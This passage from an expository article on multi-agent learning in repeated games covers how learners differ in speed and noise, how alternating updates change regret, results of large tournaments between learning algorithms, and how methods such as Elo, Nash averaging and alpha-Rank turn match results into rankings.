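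This doesn't contradict the result in the Battle of the Sexes, because the slower player in these experiments tried small variations of its strategy and compared its results after the other player had responded. The faster player made 100 or 200 updates for each of the slower player's, enough to settle on a best response. The swap-regret learner was only about half as fast as its opponent, and it judged its actions by the moves its opponent had already made, so it didn't account for how the opponent would respond.

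### Erratic learners and learners that change speed

Learners can also differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) had players occasionally compare their current action with the alternative and switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gain)). A player with a high β nearly always switches to a better action, while one with a low β often makes mistakes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the player with the higher β defected more and earned more.

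The more erratic player won in a game with the structure of Chicken. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, a lone defector got 1.5 and a lone cooperator 0.1, and mutual defection gave both players nothing. Suppose the erratic player, with β = 2, is the lone cooperator and its opponent has β = 16. When the erratic player reconsiders, it switches to defection 45% of the time, because doing so lowers its payoff by only 0.1. Its opponent now earns nothing and switches to cooperation 83% of the time when it reconsiders. The erratic player then earns 1.5, and it switches back only 27% of the time when it reconsiders, because doing so would lower its payoff by 0.5.

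A learner can change its learning rate during a match. Under the rule of thumb "win or learn fast", it adapts slowly while winning and quickly while losing. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) proved in *Cautious Optimism* that if all players use their method of varying the learning rate, each player's external regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Against arbitrary opponents, it still grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

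Low regret doesn't determine which learner gets its preferred equilibrium, though. Once two learners in the Battle of the Sexes have settled on A, the column player earns 0.1 a round and would earn nothing by switching to B, so its regret stops growing even though the row player earns ten times as much.

### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes matches, both learners updated simultaneously after each round. In alternating play, the row player updates first, and the column player then responds to the row player's new strategy.

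The difference shows up clearly in matching pennies, where the row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise. Let x be the row player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and y the same for the column player. The row player's expected payoff is then x × y. If both players follow their payoff gradients with step size η, simultaneous updates are

x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx,

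with the old x in the second formula. Alternating updates use the new x there. Suppose η is 0.5, the row player starts at 70% heads and the column player at 50%.

| After round | Simultaneous: row's and column's chance of heads | Alternating: row's and column's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% |
| 2 | 65%, 30% | 65%, 33% |
| 4 | 41%, 20% | 46%, 31% |
| 6 | 13%, 36% | 31%, 48% |
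| 8 | 9%, 76% | 34%, 66% |

With simultaneous updates, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 12% a round, and in round 10 the formula would give the column player more than a 100% chance of heads. With alternating updates, the players circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating updates of this kind keep x²/η + y²/η + xy constant, so the players neither drift away nor converge. Their proof allows strategies of any size, so it applies to matching pennies only while the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

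Alternating updates also produce unequal payoffs in a symmetric game. The last player to update has the advantage because it has just responded to the other's current strategy. In the alternating match, the row player loses about 0.02 a round on average if the evaluator scores after each of the column player's updates, and wins about 0.02 if the evaluator scores after each of its own. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) likewise calculates different regrets for the same player before and after the opponent's update.

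Bailey and colleagues score every strategy twice, once against the opponent's strategy before the update and once against it after. They prove that, under this scoring, a player who uses the alternating rule has bounded regret against any fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does.

Later work extended the advantage of alternation to multiplicative weights. For two alternating players in a zero-sum game, researchers showed in 2022 that the sum of their external regrets grows no faster than T^(1/3), then improved the bound to T^(1/5). A thousand times as many rounds multiplies these bounds by 10 and by about 4. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (Nan and Kroer, 2026) proved that the sum grows no faster than log T, so the same increase in rounds adds only a fixed amount to the bound. The players have to know the length of the match in advance because the step size depends on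 it.

That result assumes that both players use the method. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, allow any opponent. They modify multiplicative weights so that its regret, scored twice per round in the same way, never exceeds 8 ln d for d actions (about 9 for three actions), however long the match. The bound can be this low only because half of each round's score depends on a move the learner has already seen. It isn't comparable with the √T bounds for ordinary external regret.

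Alternation doesn't help every algorithm. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that the regret of alternating fictitious play can still grow at least as fast as √T, and it does so in matching pennies from almost every starting point.

Alternating play has its largest practical benefit in programs that solve poker, where it typically makes regret matching ten to a hundred times faster. A common explanation is that the second player sees the first player's new strategy, which works like an accurate prediction of the opponent's next move. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this by giving the same information to two versions of the second player, one that added it to its running totals, as in alternating play, and one that used it to choose its next move and then discarded it.

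In a family of 2×2 zero-sum games, the version that discarded the information ended 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium, measured by how much the players could gain by best-responding to each other's average strategies. Li and Huang then tested three other explanations on 47 payoff tables and three small card and dice games. None of the standard versions reproduced the speed of alternating play, and the cause of most of the speedup remains unknown.

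## What did large tournaments between learning algorithms find?

Multiplicative weights and the swap-regret learner each beat the other in some games, so a few matches can't show whether an algorithm is good in general. Researchers have therefore held large tournaments in which every algorithm plays every other in many games.

Zawadzki and colleagues ran the main early large tournament in 2008. Zawadzki described it that year in his master's thesis, *Multiagent learning and empirical methods*, and the group posted their paper online in 2014. Earlier papers had typically introduced a new algorithm and matched it against one or two others in a few games.

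### Eleven algorithms and 600 games

Four of the eleven entrants appeared in earlier sections: Q-learning, fictitious play, AWESOME and a uniformly random player. Powers and Shoham's algorithm Meta switches between something like fictitious play, a fixed equilibrium strategy and the strategy that guarantees its security level. GIGA-WoLF, GSA and RVσ(t) (RV) follow the payoff gradient. Minimax-Q estimates the payoff in each cell and plays the mixed strategy with the best worst-case payoff, and a variant first discards actions that are never worth playing.

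The last entrant, Determined, doesn't learn. It lists the equilibria of the stage game, picks the one that gives it the highest payoff and plays its part of that equilibrium in every round.

The games came from 13 generators, programs that each produce random payoff tables of one type. Twelve of them supplied 500 tables, 100 in each of five sizes from 2×2 to 10×10. The thirteenth supplied another 100, drawn from all the strategically distinct 2×2 games. Zawadzki and colleagues rescaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

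Each of the 72,600 matches lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted toward the scores. By then Q-learning had almost stopped choosing random actions, so the scores measure the algorithms' final performance and exclude payoffs lost during learning.

### Who scored well, and against whom

Q-learning averaged 0.714 and RV 0.710, while the random player averaged 0.480. To see which gaps could be due to chance, Zawadzki and colleagues drew half of each algorithm's 13,200 scores at random, recalculated the average, and repeated this 2,500 times. The gap between Q-learning and RV could easily have been due to chance, but both were clearly ahead of the other nine.

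Q-learning was the best algorithm, or statistically tied for best, on ten of the 13 game generators. The other three generators produced the games Grab the Dollar, Guess Two Thirds of the Average and Minimum Effort. Fictitious play and Determined were among the best algorithms on all three.

Scores also depended strongly on the opponent. The table lists the best algorithms against seven of the eleven opponents. Where it lists several for one opponent, the data were not enough to tell which was best.

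| Opponent | Best algorithms against it |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Determined, Q-learning, RV |
| RV | Determined |
| GIGA-WoLF | Determined, Q-learning, RV |
| AWESOME | GIGA-WoLF, GSA, RV |
| Fictitious play | GSA, Q-learning, RV |
| Determined | AWESOME, GIGA-WoLF, GSA, Q-learning, RV |
| Minimax-Q | Q-learning |

Q-learning and RV were each among the best against eight of the eleven opponents. Fictitious play, Meta, the random player and both versions of minimax-Q were not among the best against any opponent.

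Minimax-Q was designed to earn at least its security level, but it earned less than that in 28.9% of its matches, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that it had trouble learning accurate payoffs, partly because cautious play keeps it from trying some cells of the payoff table. If its estimates are wrong, a strategy that is safe under them may not be safe in the actual game.

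### The algorithm game

If two people each pick one of the eleven algorithms to play for them, their choices form a one-shot game, which Zawadzki and colleagues call the algorithm game. Its actions are the algorithms, and the payoff for choosing A against B is A's average score against B.

They resampled the match results 10,000 times and built an algorithm game from each sample. In every game, both people did best to avoid the random player and the two versions of minimax-Q, because for each of the three, another algorithm earned more against every opponent. The same was true of GIGA-WoLF in 54.1% of the samples.

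The only equilibria in pure strategies involved Q-learning. In 90.2% of the samples, Q-learning was the best reply to itself, so neither person could gain by switching if both chose it. In the other 9.8%, Determined earned slightly more than Q-learning did against a Q-learner. The equilibrium was then for one person to choose Determined and the other Q-learning.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes the theory behind such games. Brafman and Tennenholtz defined a learning equilibrium in 2003 as a set of learning algorithms from which no player can gain by deploying a different one. Two algorithms that converge to an equilibrium of the stage game may not satisfy this condition, because one player might have earned more with an algorithm that led the match to a different outcome.

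The result for Q-learning holds only among these eleven algorithms. Unlike the optimizers and shapers in earlier sections, none of them plans changes to its strategy based on how its opponent learns. Adding an algorithm that does could remove the equilibrium.

The algorithm game also changes with the stage game. Zawadzki and colleagues built a separate algorithm game for each of 13 generators of stage games. The most common symmetric equilibrium was for both people to choose Determined, which happened for seven generators. Both choosing Q-learning was an equilibrium for four. They found no reliable pure equilibrium for tables of random payoffs, but found 22 for dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions. Many algorithms earned the maximum payoff of 1 in most dispersion games, so neither person could gain by switching.

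### How a player that never learns beats learners

Determined was the only best reply to RV, an algorithm that adapts every round and finished second overall. Zawadzki and colleagues don't explain why, but an earlier experiment suggests a reason. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) matched Q-learners against Bully, a player similar to Determined. Bully works out the other player's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action whose best reply gives Bully the highest payoff.

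They used this version of Chicken, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Defect** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bully always defected in this game. The Q-learner learned that cooperating earned 1.5 and defecting only 1, so it cooperated except when exploring. It explored by choosing a random action in 10% of rounds and so defected in 5%, which gave Bully an average of 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375 a round. Two Q-learners averaged about 2.45 each, because each match settled at random on one player's preferred equilibrium or the other's.

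These scores turn the choice of algorithm into a game of Chicken as well. The payoffs for two Bullies, and for a Q-learner facing Bully, follow from the table above:

| | Q-learning | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 2.45, 2.45 | 1.48, 3.38 |
| **Bully** | 3.38, 1.48 | 1, 1 |

Bully and Q-learning are each the better choice against the other. The Q-learner gives way because no other reply to constant defection earns more. It still loses to Bully because only the Q-learner adapts, so Bully's play determines the outcome they settle on.

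A stubborn opponent can also help the learner. In a game with the structure of the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection 1, two Q-learners often settled on defection and averaged 1.43. When Bully played a Q-learner, Bully always cooperated, the Q-learner came to cooperate too, and Bully earned 2.85. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully always defected and earned only 1.20. A player similar to tit-for-tat earned 2.95 there, but only against a Q-learner that could remember its own previous move.

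RV probably gives way to Determined, as the Q-learners did to Bully, because it moves towards whatever scores best against its opponent's current play. Determined can choose between equilibria only in games with more than one. In the tournament, 58.5% of games had just one, so Determined's advantage over other replies to RV probably came mostly from the other 41.5%.

Determined is also more limited than Bully because it considers only equilibria. As the row player in the first Stackelberg example, Determined would get the equilibrium payoff of 2, while Bully would commit to Bottom and earn 3. Both strategies require knowing the opponent's payoffs.

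### Why most algorithms did worse against themselves

Determined has an obvious problem in self-play because two copies can stick to different equilibria. Fictitious play's problem is less obvious. Suppose two copies play a dispersion game with actions A and B, where each earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. Each copy plays whichever action the other has used less.

Both copies start undecided, and half the time they pick the same action, say A. Each then expects the other to play A, so it plays B. The counts of A and B are now equal, and the program breaks ties by repeating its previous action, so both play B again. B is then ahead, so both switch to A. The copies always have the same counts, so they match in every round and earn nothing.

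Zawadzki and colleagues found 440 matches in which some algorithm had an average regret of 1, the highest possible. Nearly half were dispersion games in which fictitious play, AWESOME or Meta played a copy of itself, and they attribute these to the cycle. The cycle explains payoffs of 0, but it can't produce a regret of 1, because a player who always chose A would have matched the opponent half the time, for a regret of 0.5. For a regret of 1, the opponent must have never used at least one action in the recorded rounds.

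A little randomness would break the cycle. Q-learning explores at random early on, and it had no regret in any of its matches against fictitious play.

AWESOME also earned less in self-play. Its two copies nearly always reached the equilibrium the solver had picked, but sometimes another equilibrium would have given both a higher payoff. The three gradient algorithms also had lower averages against themselves than against others. Q-learning was the exception, scoring higher in self-play than against other opponents and higher than any other algorithm did in self-play.

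### Low regret and high payoffs

Q-learning had the lowest external regret, an average of 0.008 per round, although it has no guarantee about regret. It had zero regret in 89.5% of its matches. GIGA-WoLF and RV also had low regret, but higher than Q-learning's, although their designers proved that their regret per round approaches zero in the long run.

All eleven algorithms tended to earn higher payoffs in matches where they had lower regret. The main exception was the Traveler's Dilemma, where every algorithm except Determined tended to earn higher payoffs when its regret was higher.

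In the usual version of that game, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus 2 for the traveller who made it and minus 2 for the other. If both always claim 100, each earns 100 a round but has a regret of 1, because claiming 99 would have earned 101. Undercutting continues until both claim 2, the only equilibrium, where each earns 2 and has no regret.

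### What the averages depend on

Zawadzki and colleagues took most parameter settings from published papers, but RV's published settings performed very poorly in early tests, so they chose more aggressive ones by hand. For GIGA-WoLF, they kept the step sizes its designer had picked to produce smooth curves over a million rounds, ten times the length of these matches. This difference in treatment may account for some of the gap between the two algorithms. Q-learning has only three parameters, all easy to set, which the researchers suggest may partly explain its success.

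Each match ran only once. This is the right choice for estimating an average over many games, and the paper proves that adding new matches reduces the error more than repeating old ones. But a single match gives little information about one pairing in one game, as the Battle of the Sexes showed.

The choice of games matters too. A third of the tables were 2×2, and none was larger than 10×10. The generator for distinct 2×2 games supplied a sixth of all tables, more than twice the share of any other generator.

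Finally, the averages give all eleven opponents equal weight, including the three that nobody should choose in the algorithm game, so weak opponents make up over a quarter of each average. *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games* (2018) gives an example of how the choice of opponents can change a ranking. If A takes 100 points from a third algorithm, C, and B takes none, adding C to the tournament moves A 100 points further ahead of B, even though their results against each other are the same.

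Testing against a weak opponent can also hide differences between algorithms. Xu and colleagues found that multiplicative weights and the swap-regret learner each reached its preferred equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes against a random player. Only a match between the two showed which would settle for the other's preferred equilibrium.

### Five learners and no winner

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran their tournament to study ad hoc teams, in which agents must work with partners they know nothing about, without agreeing on anything beforehand. For example, a rescue robot might have to join a team of robots from other makers. Unlike Zawadzki and colleagues, they included no players with fixed strategies, so every opponent was learning.

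They entered five algorithms. Joint action learning (JAL) estimates the other player's action probabilities and plays a best response, and a conditional version (CJAL) estimates how those probabilities depend on its own action. WoLF-PHC follows the "win or learn fast" rule. The others were regret matching and Nash-Q, which learns every player's payoffs and plays an equilibrium of the resulting game.

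The table averages the results over three sets of games: the 21 two-player games in which both players prefer the same outcome, the 57 in which they don't, and 500 random three-player games. The first column gives payoffs as a percentage of the highest possible. The other columns give the percentage of matches that ended at a Nash equilibrium and the percentage in which the players' combined payoff was within about 5% of the maximum.

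| Algorithm | Payoff | Nash equilibrium | Highest combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 82.5 | 90.1 | 72.0 |
| CJAL | 82.6 | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.1 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Regret matching | 81.7 | 91.1 | 69.5 |
| Nash-Q | 82.6 | 88.6 | 71.4 |

The algorithms' payoffs differed by less than one percentage point, and in the two harder sets of games the differences were not statistically significant. The algorithms differed more in the outcomes their matches reached. CJAL reached the highest combined payoff most often and an equilibrium least often, and regret matching did the reverse. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that no algorithm was a clear winner and that the best choice depends on what the team wants.

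Nash-Q's persistence worked in the games without conflict, where it kept playing its part of an equilibrium until its partner played the other part, and it averaged 3.98 out of 4. In the games with conflict, it settled on a strategy in 99.9% of matches, but its matches ended at an equilibrium less often than those of JAL, WoLF-PHC or regret matching.

The two studies agree where they overlap, although Q-learning led the earlier tournament and the later one had no winner. On the generator for distinct 2×2 games, Zawadzki and colleagues also found no single best algorithm, as Q-learning tied with RV, GSA, AWESOME and Determined. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's entrants were also more alike than those in the earlier tournament, since four of the five built on Q-learning with the same learning rate and amount of random exploration.

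### Which findings have held

Stubborn players also did well in a later tournament with a much larger set of algorithms. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, entered 25 algorithms in a round robin over 144 types of 2×2 game, with matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The table gives the rank of some of them by average payoff, where 1 is best.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
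|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Random | 24 | 25 | 25 |

Bully tied for first in the longest matches, probably because slow learners need time to discover that giving way is their best reply. But when algorithms were ranked by performance against their worst opponent, Bully came 7th in the shortest matches and 20th in the longest.

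Q-learning's strong record held only for long matches. It ranked 17th out of 25 after both 100 and 1,000 rounds, and rose to 7th after 50,000. Zawadzki and colleagues recorded only the play after 90,000 rounds, so their scores left out the stage at which Q-learning is weakest. Fictitious play fell from 2nd place to 14th as matches got longer. It is given its own payoffs at the start and does not explore, but it never learns to do more than best-respond to its opponent's average past play.

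Low regret again did not guarantee high payoffs. Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and a weighted-majority algorithm all aim to minimise regret, but they finished in the lower half of almost every ranking.

The overall winner, S++, combines learning with commitment. Its strategies include versions of Bully, strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, a security-level strategy and a simple learner. It keeps updating a target based on its earnings, drops strategies that could not reach the target, and chooses among the rest. In Chicken, S++ first tries to bully a copy of itself, then switches to cooperation when that fails. It gives way to Bully. Crandall had worked on S++ before the tournament, but it also ranked near the top on the five other measures the researchers used.

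In deep reinforcement learning, two training runs of the same method can produce agents that behave quite differently. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the algorithm game to 17 ways of producing a player for two bargaining games, 14 that used neural networks and 3 that were simple rules. Li and Wellman trained ten versions of each learning method from different random seeds, simulated 20,000 negotiations for each pairing, and resampled the seeds a million times.

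Rankings here also depended on the opponents. A search-based method called G-Search-IDPPO had the third-highest average score in the first game, but ranked eighth when Li and Wellman weighted opponents by how likely they were to appear in an equilibrium of the algorithm game. Beating weak players had raised its average.

In this setting, two methods that train entirely through self-play were often the best reply to their own agents, which suggests that such agents adapt too closely to partners like themselves. In the 2008 tournament, by contrast, most algorithms earned less against a copy of themselves.

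Li and Wellman also entered a bargainer called Tough, which never accepts an offer and always demands the split that gives it the most points. It beat a rule that accepts everything, but averaged only 4.0 points out of 10 in the first game and 2.7 in the second, where delay was penalized. Every trained method averaged more than 5. Determined and Bully succeeded because their opponents learned to give in during the match. Tough's opponents, however, had finished training before the negotiations began.

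## How should match results be turned into a ranking?

A tournament produces a table of scores with a row and a column for each algorithm. The simplest ranking averages each row, but the averages depend on which algorithms entered. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays Rock, one Paper and one Scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average 0. If someone enters a second copy of Rock, Paper moves to first place and Scissors to last, because Paper now beats two opponents and Scissors loses to two.

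| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Second Rock | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | – | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | – | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | – | −1 | 0 | −1/3 |

Paper now leads and Scissors is last, although every program plays exactly as before.

### Removing the weakest players

The same thing happens among real learning algorithms. In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy and Métivier (2010) matched twelve algorithms in 100 random 3×3 games, with up to three million rounds per match, and ranked them by total payoff. UCB came first. M3, which follows Q-learning's estimates but falls back on its security strategy when those estimates are low, came second, and S came third.

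They then removed the last-placed algorithm, deleted every payoff earned against it, and ranked the rest again, repeating this until only one was left. The same matches now gave the order M3, S, UCB. Q-learning fell from seventh to ninth, and Bully, which never learns, rose from ninth to seventh.

Elimination reduces what an algorithm can gain by beating players that nobody would use, but copies of an algorithm can still change the result. In the example with two Rocks, Scissors goes out first, and Paper then beats both Rocks and wins the tournament. The ranking also depends on the choice of games. In Bouzy and Métivier's later tournaments with elimination, Exp3 finished sixth in general-sum games but first in zero-sum games and in games where both players receive the same payoff.

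### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a single rating r. The predicted probability that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Under the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. After each game, both ratings move by a fixed factor, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the result and the prediction. With a factor of 32, the higher-rated player in this example loses about 20 points if it is defeated.

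Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Rock, Paper and Scissors therefore all get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match between Paper and Rock, although Paper always wins. Adding a second Rock makes the predictions worse. If every pair plays equally often, Paper settles 92 points above the two Rocks and Scissors settles 92 points below them. Elo then predicts that Paper will beat Scissors 74% of the time, although Scissors always wins.

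Elo ratings can reproduce all the win rates if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to 0. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, so an even match has log-odds of 0 and a 99% chance of winning has log-odds of 4.6.

Go programs have broken this condition. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight programs including these three, the ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Their extension, multidimensional Elo, gives each player two further numbers, x and y, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the predicted log-odds that player i beats player j. This term can be positive for each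 winner in a cycle, and the extended model predicted the right favourite in all three pairings. It improves the predictions but doesn't produce a ranking, because a cycle has no best player.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose Nash averaging, a ranking method whose results don't change when copies of a program are added. It starts from an algorithm game like that of Zawadzki and colleagues, but the payoff is the log-odds of winning, so the game is always zero-sum. The game's equilibrium is a mixture of programs that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A program's Nash average is its average log-odds of winning against this mixture.

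With one copy of each rock-paper-scissors program, the equilibrium gives each a weight of 1/3. If a second Rock is added, Paper and Scissors keep 1/3 each and the two Rocks share the remaining third. Every program's Nash average is 0 in both cases. With the second Rock included, a plain average of the log-odds would give Paper +1.15 and Scissors −1.15 if each winning move wins 99% of the time.

This stability comes with sensitivity to small changes elsewhere. The next table shows two cases from a family of three-player examples by Balduzzi and colleagues, with results in the order A, B, C.

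| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A beats B** | 80% | 83% |
| **B beats C** | 80% | 83% |
| **A beats C** | 45% | 55% |
| **Plain average of log-odds** | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.6, 0, −0.6 |
| **Equilibrium weights** | 47%, 7%, 47% | 100%, 0, 0 |
| **Nash average** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.6, −0.2 |

In case 1 the three players form a cycle, and Nash averaging ranks them equally. In case 2 A beats both others, so the equilibrium consists of A alone. Only results against A then count, and C loses to A by less than B does, so C ranks above B even though B beats C 83% of the time. An evaluator who estimated the win rate between A and C from 100 games could easily get either case by chance.

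General-sum games add another difficulty, because an algorithm game can then have several equilibria with different payoffs, and no efficient method is known for finding even one in general. Small cases are still manageable. *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, which appeared in the previous section, gives the results of UCB, S and a greedy player that best-responds to its opponent's last move, over 1,000 random games. That paper lists separate scores for the row and column players, and averaging them gives this algorithm game:

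| | Against UCB | Against greedy | Against S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UCB** | 4.44 | 4.09 | 5.82 | 4.78 |
| **Greedy** | 4.51 | 3.08 | 4.68 | 4.09 |
| **S** | 4.24 | 4.35 | 4.92 | 4.50 |

UCB has the highest average score. The greedy player has the lowest, but it is the best reply to UCB. In the symmetric equilibrium, both people choose UCB about 94% of the time and the greedy player 6%. S gets no weight, although its average is the second highest. The greedy player is in the equilibrium because it leads by only 0.07 as a reply to UCB, and individual scores changed by up to 0.12 when the matches were repeated. Without that lead, UCB alone would be the equilibrium.

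According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), earlier extensions of Nash averaging to general-sum games with more than two players didn't guarantee that adding copies would leave the ratings unchanged. The paper proposes a general method that does.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoid computing an equilibrium. They imagine a population of m individuals that all use the same algorithm. Occasionally one individual switches to another algorithm at random. The others compare payoffs and tend to copy whichever algorithm earns more, until one of the two has taken over the whole population. If the newcomer earns Δ more than the algorithm already in use, the probability that it takes over is

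(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is 0. The number α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer that earns 1 point more takes over 9.6% of the time, an equal one 2% and one that earns 1 point less 0.07%.

These probabilities define a random process that moves from one dominant algorithm to another. α-Rank orders the algorithms by the share of time the process spends on each in the long run. An algorithm that others easily replace gets almost no time, and algorithms in a cycle share the time. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a third.

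Adding a copy of a strategy can change an α-Rank ordering. If a second Rock is added to Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper can replace either Rock, and either Rock can replace Scissors, so the process leaves Scissors twice as fast as before. In the long run it spends about 40% of its time on Paper and 20% on each of the other three strategies, so Paper ranks first again.

α-Rank does have a practical advantage in general-sum games, because its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of algorithms. It also gives a single answer where there are several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, the process spends half its time at each of the two outcomes where the players coordinate.

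### A separate table for each seat

Elo and Nash averaging give each algorithm one rating, so an evaluator using them on an asymmetric game must first average the results over both seatings. The algorithm rated highest this way can be the wrong choice for a particular seat. In the invented game below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first, and the two payoffs add up to 1.

| | Column player A | Column player B |
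|---|---|---|
| **Row player A** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Row player B** | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.60 |

In the two matches between A and B, A averages 0.525 and B averages 0.475. A therefore ranks first, and it is the better row player against either opponent. But B is the better column player. It earns 0.50 against row player A and 0.60 against row player B, while A earns 0.40 and 0.55 as column player against the same opponents. B is the better choice for someone who only needs a column player.

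The remedy is to treat the row algorithm and the column algorithm as separate choices, each with its own table of payoffs. An equilibrium is then a pair of algorithms, here A for the rows and B for the columns. α-Rank does the same by keeping a separate population for each role. Its process moves between pairs of algorithms, and in this game it settles on this same pair if α is large.

Nash averaging also has a two-sided version, which Balduzzi and colleagues designed for testing agents on tasks. One player chooses among the agents, and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for them. The same method works for a zero-sum game between row algorithms and column algorithms. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to the scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The best programs had a higher plain average than the human player, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first because the equilibrium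 put more weight on games that were difficult for the programs.

*Nash without Numbers* (2026) presents a variant that needs only rankings or grades, not scores, so different games don't have to share a scale. In its test on Atari results, each agent received one of four grades on each game. The agent Rainbow was strongest even when an adversary could choose the games.

### Tests with an opponent trained to win

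All of these methods compare the entrants only with each other, so an algorithm can rank first and still have a weakness that no entrant exploits. To look for one, an evaluator can train a new opponent to beat the algorithm. The algorithm starts each match afresh and follows its usual rule, while the opponent improves from match to match. The trained opponent's margin of victory is an estimate of the algorithm's exploitability.

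To estimate how exploitable each of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs was, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight opponents against it, using Q-learning and IMPALA with memories of one, three, five and ten rounds, and recorded the program's largest loss. Estimates from matches among the 43 programs take less computation, but for some programs they were only about half as high. The estimate from trained opponents is still a lower limit, because a better training method might find a larger loss.

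Taking a maximum can also make a player look worse than it is. A uniformly random player can't lose to anyone on average, but its worst result against the 43 programs was a loss of 9.31 points. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this may come from picking the largest of many noisy estimates. Repeating the worst match with new random numbers would remove that part of the error.

Their benchmark combines the two scores by subtracting exploitability from average return. Greenberg leads the programs with 284.50, followed by Iocainebot with 250.00 and Biopic with 159.70. The equal weighting affects the order further down, where Phasenbott ranks two places below Shofar because it is 95 points more exploitable, although it earns 80 points more per match. If exploitability counted less than about 85% as much as return, Phasenbott would rank above Shofar.

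The best learner in the study, PopRL, trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against a second learner of its own kind, which looked for weaknesses in PopRL's play. It scored 247.02, almost level with Iocainebot. Since PopRL was tested against the same programs it had trained against, this score doesn't show how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

A newer approach adds trained opponents to the list of entrants. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) builds the algorithm game for its current players, computes an equilibrium mixture, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the list and repeats. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the training step in *Code-Space Response Oracles* with a language model that writes a program to beat the mixture. After 20 repetitions, they tested the resulting mixtures on the rock-paper-scissors benchmark.

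| Method | Average return | Exploitability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, revising programs that lose | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Language model, evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Standard PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The evolutionary search was the least exploitable of the methods that wrote programs, but it earned only a third as much as the method that revised losing programs. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak players gradually drop out of the equilibrium, so new programs gain little by exploiting them. The benchmark's average return rewards exploiting weak players because it counts every program equally. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to the equilibrium when expecting only strong opponents, and to the average when expecting a mixture of strong and weak ones.

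### How recent leaderboards handle these problems

Elo-style ratings remain common despite their weaknesses. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking system of Kaggle's Game Arena, where 39 language models had played 147,015 matches in ten games. The system fits the Bradley–Terry model, which uses Elo's formula but estimates all the ratings at once. Each game has the same total weight, however many matches it contributed. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under each of six other ways of combining the results.

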